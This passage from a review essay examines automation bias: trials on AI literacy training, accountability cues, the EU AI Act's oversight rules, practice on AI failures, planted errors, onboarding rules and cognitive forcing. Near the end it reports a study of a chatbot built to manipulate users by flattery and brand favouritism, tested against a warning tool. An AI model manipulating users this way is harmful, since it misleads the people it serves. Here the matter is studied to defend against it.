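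To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random. Half of a pool of physicians would take the course, and half of each group would then have access to the AI. Comparing trained and untrained physicians who had the AI would show how the course affected their performance with it. Comparing the two groups without AI would show whether the course had simply made people better at diagnosis. The study by Goh and colleagues covers one half of this design and the Pakistani trial covers the other, but with different physicians.

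In the American trial, physicians who had used such chatbots at least monthly scored 79% with GPT-4, while those with similar chatbot experience scored 74% without it. Physicians who had used chatbots less scored 76% with or without GPT-4. Familiarity may help, but the interval around the five-point gain runs from −7 to 16 points, and physicians who choose to use chatbots frequently may differ in other ways.

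Even if the Pakistani training did produce the larger gain, it may have worked by making physicians accept more advice. The American physicians' main problem was probably under-reliance. The model scored 92% on their cases by itself, but physicians who had it did barely better than those who didn't. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain part of the gap between the model alone and the physicians using it, because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the model and the physicians wrote their own. Teaching people to get better answers from an AI could therefore raise their scores a lot without helping them spot bad ones. Qazi and colleagues' trial, which included planted errors, suggests that trained physicians are still not very good at spotting them.

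Medical schools tend to combine a lesson with practice, which makes the lesson's effect just as hard to isolate. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did, so they could tell that it had influenced them but apparently not whether it had helped. All of the students had heard the lecture, so the study can't show whether more of them would have got worse without it.

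Researchers have also studied shorter lessons for the general public. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists AI literacy among the factors that affect people's trust and reliance, and cites Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). But a lesson can change how much people rely on an AI without making them better at choosing when to rely on it.

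### Making people answer for the result

Perhaps people know that the AI makes mistakes but don't feel that catching them is their job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that holding people accountable might help.

Experiments on students give some support to the idea that holding people accountable reduces their errors when they use automated aids. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right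 either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the more reliable one, but only when they were not held accountable.

Professionals responded differently from students. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline-type pilots made no significant difference in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this analysis came after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The results probably differ because students in an experiment have little at stake until the experimenters hold them accountable, whereas pilots already expect to answer for their flights.

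A recent trial with doctors fits this explanation. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned Chinese physicians to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed. Three groups read a statement at the start about who was responsible for the outcome, and saw a matching prompt before confirming their answers.

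| Who was responsible | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician, fully | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers, equally | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic" responsibility, with a cue when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility had no measurable effect, perhaps because they already assumed it. Sharing the responsibility equally seemed to lower accuracy, though the difference from the control group could be chance (*p* = 0.07). The cue at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

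It isn't clear why the cue worked. Physicians in the shared-responsibility and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. All four groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the dynamic group must have done much better at choosing which diagnoses to change, or what to change them to. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made people feel less personally accountable, but they didn't measure this. Since the other groups also saw prompts about responsibility before confirming, the wording of the cue may have mattered as much as its timing.

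Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the 71.7% was higher than the AI's own accuracy, or whether the cue helped physicians reject bad advice or accept good advice. A cue that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree can't help when both make the same mistake. With 24 physicians per group, the result needs repeating before a hospital builds the cue into its software.

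If this result does hold up, it supports reminding people of their role while they are deciding, which is different from having them sign a policy in advance. Blame also has a drawback that none of these experiments measured. A physician who expects to be blamed for following a wrong AI, but not for overruling a correct one, has a reason to overrule the AI too often.

### Awareness in European law

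The EU's AI Act relies on both literacy and awareness. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organisations that supply or use AI systems to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. An amending regulation changed this on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, these organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, and regulators will judge those measures rather than the level of literacy staff reach.

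The change was a compromise between the Council, which represents national governments and had wanted a purely voluntary approach, and the Parliament, which had wanted a more prescriptive one (A&O Shearman, *Digital omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duty remains binding whatever the system's level of risk. But AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that an employer doesn't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of competence.

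Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must supply each system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (which the article calls "automation bias"), and disregard or override that output. The amending regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed all the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

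Some evidence supports including awareness of automation bias in the Act. In Skitka's study, students who learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions, while ordering students to check had no clear effect. But when the system failed to flag an event, those who had learned about the bias missed it as often as the others did. Similarly, a radiologist who knows about automation bias could still overlook a cancer that the software didn't mark.

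The experiments give much less support to the idea that awareness is enough. Physicians with 20 hours of training were still less accurate when the advice they received contained errors, and none of the trials above shows that a literacy course makes people better at catching an AI's mistakes. An employer can meet its duty under the amended Article 4 with a course that has never been tested for this effect. To find out whether its staff can oversee the system, the employer would have to give them cases in which the AI is wrong, mixed with enough cases in which it is right, and count both the errors they catch and the correct answers they wrongly override.

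## Does practice on cases where the AI fails work better?

Practice on cases where the AI fails shows people examples of its mistakes in a setting where a wrong decision harms nobody. It could help by making people check the AI's answers more often, or by teaching them where errors occur so that they know which answers to check. A stern warning that the AI makes mistakes might also make people check more often, but it wouldn't teach them which answers to check.

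*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how trust might build up without practice on the system's failures. Each correct answer from the system raises a person's trust, so the person checks a little less. Usually nothing goes wrong, which rewards checking less, and the cycle repeats until the system makes its first error and the person accepts it. Dratsch and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they began their mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions. One failure lowers trust much more than one success raises it, so a failure during training might break the cycle early.

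### Meeting failures in training

The main experiments on this idea come from Manzey's group in Berlin and use a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a repair. The operator can check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for only ten seconds. Because every reading takes a click, the researchers can measure how much operators check.

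In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, with 24 participants, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. There is less evidence on whether they also followed fewer wrong diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants, about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. These tended to be people who hadn't checked properly, but five errors are too few to measure how many the training prevented.

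In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a companion experiment in which the training failures were missed alarms. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. The experiment therefore compares a warning plus practice on failures with the same warning alone.

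The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm, although the groups were very small (the percentages imply eight people out of ten against two out of eleven). By the second missed alarm, the students who had only heard the warning were doing almost as well, apparently because they had learned from the first. So the main benefit of practice may be that people learn this lesson in training rather than in live work, which is still very valuable if the first missed alarm would otherwise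 involve a real patient.

The practice made almost no difference to whether students followed a wrong diagnosis. At the end, about 74% of students across both groups followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Both groups had opened an average of about 60% of the readings relevant to checking earlier diagnoses. The students had seen the aid overlook faults and had started watching for faults themselves, but they still trusted its diagnoses.

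The opposite happened in the experiment with wrong diagnoses in training. Bahner and colleagues report that those trainees checked diagnoses more but didn't watch the system more closely while no alarm was showing. In both cases, people became more careful only with the part of the aid they had seen fail. This would be sensible if the other part were reliable, but a course that covers only one kind of failure gives trainees an incomplete picture of the system.

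Still, the drop in overlooked faults is notable because Skitka's briefings, including the one that explained automation bias, didn't reduce omission errors. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but missing a fault may teach people to keep checking when the system gives no warning, in a way that an explanation doesn't.

### How long one failure protects people

Manzey and colleagues tested a larger group of 88 engineering students on a version of the same simulation. After two practice sessions on earlier days, half the students saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

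| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant and is the best evidence here that seeing a wrong diagnosis makes people less likely to follow the next one. But nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by only one person. Groups of 22 are too small to tell whether the protection faded or this result was chance.

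The data on checking are more encouraging. In the longer sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify correct diagnoses, against 92.0% for the others, and the gap didn't change significantly over the two hours. They also didn't take significantly longer to check. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, so they kept checking after most of their distrust had gone.

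The results fit less well with the idea that a long run of correct advice makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, trust rose as it gave more correct diagnoses, but six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of 22 after 20. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of run length. A short run may be enough to make people vulnerable, or the runs in a two-hour session may be too short to resemble months of work with a reliable system.

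More checking also doesn't guarantee that people take in what they see, a problem Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these five what they had seen, four couldn't report it correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, but it was much lower than normal.

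In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. A course that rewards trainees for opening the right screens could therefore produce people who do so and still accept the error. It would be better to plant wrong answers in the final exercise and count how many the trainees reject.

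Researchers disagree about how well practice on automation failures works. Lyell and colleagues list exposure to such failures among the countermeasures that have had little success. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, went further and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Two years later, Manzey and colleagues suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success, since a method that cuts errors from 20% to 5% helps but doesn't prevent them all. The rest depends on which failures people practise on. For the students who practised on missed alarms, the training would appear to succeed or fail depending on which of the aid's errors one counted.

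None of these comparisons establishes human-AI synergy. In Bahner and colleagues' test, the aid correctly handled 11 of 14 faults (79%), but they don't report how many a person would have handled alone or how accurate the trained and untrained students were overall. It's also unclear whether practice made people reject correct advice more often. In the simulation, the readings settle whether a diagnosis is right, so someone who checks more has little reason to reject a good one. But mammograms are often ambiguous, and a radiologist who looks at one more suspiciously might reject a correct diagnosis.

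### Teaching people where the AI is weak

A spacecraft simulator has a handful of possible faults, so its designers can choose which ones people practise. An AI that reads photographs or answers questions can fail in far more ways, and the people who run it may not know what those ways are. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for automatically finding suitable lessons for onboarding, a short training stage before people start working with the AI.

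1. An algorithm represents each past case as a point, placing similar cases close together. It then searches for neighbourhoods where people relied on the AI too much or too little.
2. A large language model describes each neighbourhood in words. It revises the description over several rounds, using contrasts between cases, so that the words pick out this neighbourhood rather than cases in general.
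3. The description becomes a rule about what to do with such cases, for example to ignore the AI on photographs taken at night.
4. People learn the rules during onboarding, before they use the AI for real.

The search looks for cases where people's behaviour needs correcting, which are not always the cases where the AI is weakest. If everyone already ignores the AI on night photographs, they don't need a lesson about them. If people keep overruling it on photographs of busy streets, where it is excellent, they need to learn to trust it more. The method can therefore address under-reliance as well as over-reliance, which a course of only AI failures can't.

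In a lesson built on such a rule, the trainee could judge a sample case while seeing the AI's answer, then learn the correct answer, and then the rule. Further cases from inside and outside the neighbourhood would test whether the trainee can tell them apart. The outside cases matter because a trainee who sees only the AI's errors may conclude that it is usually wrong.

In the earlier example of scans with implants, the team's error rate was 12.5% when the radiologist judged only the implant scans, compared with 20% for her alone and 22.5% for the AI alone. If the rule is vague and she also replaces the AI's reading with her own on a fifth of the ordinary scans, the error rate on ordinary scans rises from 5% to 8%. The team's overall rate rises to 14%, which is still well below the rate for her or the AI alone. So a rule doesn't need to be perfect to help, as long as she is better than the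 AI on the cases it describes.

Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding in user studies on detecting objects in images and answering questions, and concluded that it "can lead to more accurate human-AI teams". The method may not help on every task, and the team may not be more accurate than the AI working alone.

Onboarding probably works best when people can recognise at a glance the kind of case where the AI tends to fail, such as a photograph taken at night. It's much harder to recognise a question on which a chatbot will confuse two similar laws, and someone who could might not need the chatbot. More generally, Berger and colleagues point out that people struggle to learn when the features that would predict the right answer are missing or opaque. If an AI's errors look just like its correct answers, no set of examples will teach people to tell them apart.

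People may not need to experience an AI's failures if someone can explain them well. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that such explanations improved performance when people worked with an AI on a task where conditions keep changing. These explanations are more specific than a warning that the AI can be wrong. One way to produce them is to train a second, simpler model on the AI's past mistakes and turn its rules into warnings, such as "often wrong for self-employed applicants".

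The result from Rieger and colleagues makes the case for practice less clear. Skitka's students also did better when they learned about the specific errors people make with automation than when they were only ordered to check. Perhaps much of the benefit of practice comes from specific information, which an explanation could provide with less effort. But an explanation can only cover weaknesses someone has already identified, and people still have to remember it at the right moment. A fair test would compare people given the explanation, people given practice on the same weaknesses, and people given neither.

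Berger and colleagues, who include Rieger, expect this kind of guidance to help most when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases. In the implant example, if the radiologist were even worse than the AI at reading implant scans, an accurate lesson about the AI's weakness would only lead her to replace its readings with worse ones.

### Planting errors in live work

Training before people start work can't remind them of errors months later. An alternative is to plant occasional errors in their work and see whether they catch them. Airport security has a well-developed version of this called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener responds as she would to a real threat, she then sees a message that the object was artificial. She also gets a message if she misses it.

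Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one. Planted images give screeners bombs to find and let their employers record how often they find them. The correct answer for a planted image is known in advance, whereas feedback on ordinary cases depends on someone discovering the answer later.

Threat image projection plants threats for screeners to find, and a similar method for AI advice would plant wrong suggestions. A hospital could add an old scan with a confirmed diagnosis to a radiologist's queue, attach a false AI reading, and show her the correct diagnosis as soon as she had decided. Altering the AI's reading for a current patient would be much riskier, because the patient could be left with a false diagnosis if the software failed to reveal the planted error.

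A screener's detection rate on planted items means little without her false-alarm rate on bags that contain no threat. She could catch every planted weapon by sending every bag for a manual search, but this would cause long queues. It also matters whether planted items resemble real ones. If the stored images have slightly unnatural edges, or the same few knives keep coming back, she may become very good at spotting planted items without getting better at finding real weapons.

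For AI advice, false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit. Take the 98%-accurate AI again, which makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose planted errors make the reviewer more alert, so that she catches 50% of the real errors instead of 30%, which is four more. If she also wrongly overrules just five more of the AI's 980 correct answers, total accuracy falls. Planting errors could still be worthwhile when missing an error does far more harm than overruling a correct answer, as when the error lets a bomb onto a plane.

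Planting errors also makes the AI appear less accurate. Adding 20 false suggestions to those 1,000 cases would double the number of errors and reduce the AI's apparent accuracy from 98% to about 96%. Telling the reviewer each time that an error was planted should limit the damage to her trust, but she may start to assume that anything odd is another test and click through a real error. Planting errors very often makes this more likely, while planting them very rarely gives her little practice. The right frequency has to be found by measuring how many real errors she catches and how many correct answers she wrongly changes, because once people expect planted errors, their detection rate on them will look good at almost any frequency.

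### When the AI changes

What people learn about an AI's weaknesses can become outdated even if nobody updates the software. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for treating severe infections, explain that a model can get worse as record-keeping, clinical practice, patients or monitoring equipment change. It can also do worse in hospitals whose patients differ from those it was trained on. A nurse who learned the system's weaknesses in one hospital could therefore be wrong about them after moving to another.

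A new version of the AI can make the old lesson harmful. Suppose an update fixes the AI's problem with implants, so that it now misreads only 5% of all scans. The radiologist still follows the rule she learned and judges every implant scan herself, misreading 20% of them. The team's error rate stays at 12.5%, while the AI alone would now have an error rate of 5%. A hospital that monitors only the team's results would not notice the problem, because those results haven't changed.

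Or the update might fix implants but introduce errors on scans from a particular machine. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that the radiologist's training wouldn't help much with the new errors. Their students didn't apply a lesson about missed alarms to wrong diagnoses from the same aid on the same afternoon, so a lesson about one version's errors seems unlikely to protect people against different errors in the next.

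Automatic methods such as the one from Mozannar and colleagues could make old lessons easier to replace. A hospital could run each new version of the AI on a stored set of scans with confirmed diagnoses, drop the rules that no longer hold and search for new weak spots. But the method also needs records of where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and these don't exist yet for a new version. The hospital would have to use records from the old version, or have a few radiologists try the new one on stored scans before everyone else starts using it.

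## Do forced pauses and help on request make people think?

Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision, such as a 30-second wait or a button that people must press to see the AI's advice. A lesson about an AI's weaknesses can go out of date when the AI changes, but this step stays the same whatever mistakes the AI makes. Designers hope that people will use the step to think about the case, but people can also wait 30 seconds without thinking about it.

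### From medical checklists to AI

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors who know enough to make the right diagnosis sometimes settle on the wrong one too soon. A doctor who sees an anxious young man with chest pain may quickly decide he is having a panic attack. A checklist of dangerous causes makes her consider a blood clot in the lung before she sends him home. In a diagnostic time-out, she stops before deciding and asks what else could explain the symptoms. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance does.

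They explain the difference with a two-process account of thinking, in which people make most decisions quickly and automatically (System 1) and only sometimes reason slowly and deliberately (System 2). Fast thinking usually works well, and much of an expert's skill is recognising familiar patterns. But fast thinking can also lead to predictable errors, and people avoid slow thinking because it takes effort.

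Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the advice, rarely assessing each piece on its merits. This would explain why adding explanations has done little to reduce over-reliance. If people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, a bad explanation can reassure them as much as a good one. A forced step is meant to interrupt this habit long enough for people to read the explanation.

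### The meal experiment

To test this, Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, so people could often catch the error by looking at the photograph.

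The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed 199 of them. They excluded 49 who mostly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't report. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. When a design included AI, the AI was wrong on three of the 12 questions.

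Two designs displayed the AI's suggestion and a short explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- **On request:** people saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Judge, then update:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

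The table gives the share of questions on which people identified the right ingredient to remove. The AI alone would have scored 75%.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people given plain explanations found the right ingredient in only 8% of cases, compared with 49% for people without AI on the same cases. Forcing raised the figure to 27% and cut the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%. It therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing the bad advice.

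The gain was smaller on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got both choices right 9% of the time with forcing, 3% with plain explanations and 18% without AI. Across all questions, they got both right 33% of the time with forcing, 35% with plain explanations and 17% without AI.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. Judging from the number of decisions they analysed, only about 44 people used each design, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between waiting and clicking a button.

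### What forcing cost on correct advice

Forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but barely changed overall accuracy, so it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that last figure, but the earlier formula gives an estimate of (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75, or about 67%, with forcing and 72% with plain explanations. In 100 questions, forcing therefore added almost five correct answers where the AI was wrong and removed almost four where it was right.

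These estimates are calculated from rounded, statistically adjusted means with standard errors of two or three points, so the true loss on correct advice might be zero or twice the estimate. The change in the total is less uncertain. Buçinca and colleagues predicted that forcing would improve the total, but the prediction failed.

Still, forcing probably made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more sceptical. It reduced the share of wrong suggestions they followed by 16 points. If they had simply ignored the AI on an extra 16% of questions, chosen at random, and done as well on those as people without AI, their accuracy would have risen by about eight points when the AI was wrong and fallen by about ten when it was right. It actually rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell by about five when it was right.

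The team was still 18 points less accurate than the AI alone. Over-reliance explains only part of this gap, because people using forcing also gave the wrong answer on about a third of the questions that the AI got right. Even if they had corrected all of the AI's errors, they would only have matched its 75% accuracy, so reducing over-reliance alone could not have produced human-AI synergy for these participants. Some of them may have had little interest in the task, which paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and a radiologist would presumably take more care over a scan.

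### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split participants at the median score.

| | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition, all questions | 66% | 68% |
| High need for cognition, AI wrong | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition, all questions | 45% | 44% |
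| Low need for cognition, AI wrong | 9% | 26% |

They conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy thinking more than it helped others, and warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for that difference is weaker than it sounds. When the AI was wrong, both groups became significantly better at identifying the ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The results diverged only on the full task, where people who enjoy thinking improved significantly (from 2% to 11%) and the others did not (from 3% to 6%). A gain that is significant in only one group doesn't establish that the two groups' gains differ.

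When the AI gave plain explanations, the high group followed 77% of its wrong suggestions, against 50% for the low group. The low group more often gave a different wrong answer, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was better at catching errors. Still, the high group's result means that people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily think about the advice they are given.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant across all participants. People with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit most from forcing, but they also objected to it most, with statistically significant drops in trust and liking. Participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that picks the interface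 its staff prefer may let more errors through.

### Thinking during the wait, or just losing trust?

A wait could reduce over-reliance without making anyone think, if people take slowness as a sign that the software is struggling. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) studied this effect in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. According to *Worth the Wait?*, a 2026 paper on chatbot response times, their explanation is that people think a slow algorithm is working hard but don't give it credit for the effort, because they expect predictions to be easy for an algorithm. In the meal experiment, the 30-second message about processing the image may have given people a reason to distrust the AI as well as time to look at the plate.

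In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found that people doing simple visual recognition tasks followed a slower algorithm more if it was good and somewhat less if it was bad. This fits better with people using the delay to think than with the delay only reducing trust, which should make them follow good advice less too. In interviews, participants described using the wait to reflect on their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, presents the same studies as evidence that slowness can give people time for deliberate thought.

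This supports the idea that people can use a delay well, but it compares good and bad algorithms, not one algorithm's right and wrong answers. Participants may have become better at judging the algorithm as a whole without becoming better at spotting particular errors. They could also use the wait to keep looking at the picture, whereas a tenant waiting for a chatbot to explain a clause in her lease may not know what to think about until the answer arrives.

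Experiments with chatbots show that delays also change how people see the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), every response came from the same model, but people judged the quality of a response differently depending on how long it took. They didn't report more mental effort. This fits the view that people treat speed as information about the answer, but they may also have thought more without finding it a burden.

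Both explanations could be true, and how much each contributes probably depends on what the screen shows during the wait. A message that the software is still processing encourages people to judge the software, whereas asking them to note the most worrying feature of the scan gives them a task without suggesting that the AI is slow.

A 30-second wait on each case would also take an hour a day from a doctor who reviews 120 cases, and for most of that hour she would be waiting for correct advice. In a busy emergency department, she might spend the pause on another patient, which would delay the answer without adding any thought. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. Limiting the wait to a tenth of the cases would reduce the hour to six minutes,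 but it would leave people unprotected against the AI's confident errors.

### Help on request

A button for requesting advice takes less time than a forced pause. Buçinca and colleagues expected it to be a light form of forcing, because someone who asks for an explanation may be more inclined to read it. They also cite evidence that people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for when it contradicts their first idea. But people can click the button before they have thought about the case, or never click it and miss good advice.

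The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, compared optional with compulsory help in a much larger experiment, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The team gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of scenarios designed to trigger common biases. One group had no AI, one could consult a chatbot, and one had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to use a chatbot, but theirs was instructed to encourage reflection rather than give answers.

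In one scenario, a taxi driver chooses a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time over one that makes them late 15% of the time. After an unlucky delay, people tend to switch to the worse route. Without AI, the delay raised the share choosing the worse route by 32 percentage points. When people had to consult the chatbot, the increase was 10 points, significantly less than in either of the other chatbot groups. Another scenario tested whether people would stick with an inferior meeting room because they had already paid for it. Paying a large fee rather than a small one raised the share who kept the room by 29 points without AI and by 16 points when people had to consult the chatbot. The optional and reflective versions made no significant difference.

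Requiring people to consult the chatbot did harm when its advice was bad. In one scenario, a magazine seller had added a pointless subscription option to make the most expensive one look like a bargain. BIT's user testing showed that the chatbot could recognise this trick and still recommend the expensive option. People who had to consult it became more likely to fall for the trick, and there was some evidence that people with optional access did too.

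BIT tested whether AI reduces people's own biases, not whether people catch the AI's errors, but its results still illustrate a weakness of help on request. If a button makes people ask for advice less often, it can limit the influence of good advice as well as bad. The reflective chatbot's weaker results on the taxi and meeting-room scenarios suggest that when the AI is right, telling people the answer can help more than encouraging them to find it.

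The extra steps made many participants quit. BIT reports that 94% of those without AI finished, compared with 83% with optional help, 70% with compulsory help and 65% with the reflective version. The uneven dropout makes the comparisons less reliable, because the people who stayed may differ from those who left. It also gives some idea of how people react to a slower interface when they are free to abandon it. Hospital staff can't leave in the same way, but they can send the chatbot a one-word message and carry on.

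### Where forcing failed

Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). The 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies. The designs failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

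The type of error may explain the difference from the meal experiment. A person who looks at the plate again may see the rice that the AI missed, but a biased recommendation may look reasonable in every individual case. Suppose an AI recommends calling the police in 60% of crises involving black men and 40% of otherwise identical crises involving white men. Someone would have to compare many cases to notice the bias, so thinking longer about one wouldn't reveal it.

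Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on similar decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. *Just Following AI Orders*, another paper on the research, reports that both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased system told them what to do. When the system only flagged something about the case and left the choice to them, their decisions stayed unbiased, and they didn't have to detect the system's bias for this to work.

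Forcing people to respond also added no clear benefit in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot designed to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Some participants had a second program that warned them when it detected manipulation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without protection and 53.7% with the warnings. When each warning also required a written reply, they followed 63.0%, not significantly different from either figure. With about 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that requiring a reply made the warnings less effective, but it gives no reason to require one.

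*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites research in which forcing may even have increased automation bias. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many alerts that they stop paying attention. A compulsory step on every case could have the same effect, since people who have typed a reason for agreeing 200 times may type it without thinking.

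Forcing also doesn't change the information people get. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that these designs still explain only the AI's recommendation and offer nothing useful about the alternatives. In the meal experiment, when the AI missed the rice, it listed four replacements for another ingredient, with figures for each. A participant who studied those figures carefully was still comparing replacements for the wrong ingredient.

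### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain differently why people accept bad advice. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit, though not necessarily consciously. Over-reliance then depends on how hard checking is and how much people gain from being right, so it isn't an unavoidable weakness of human thinking.

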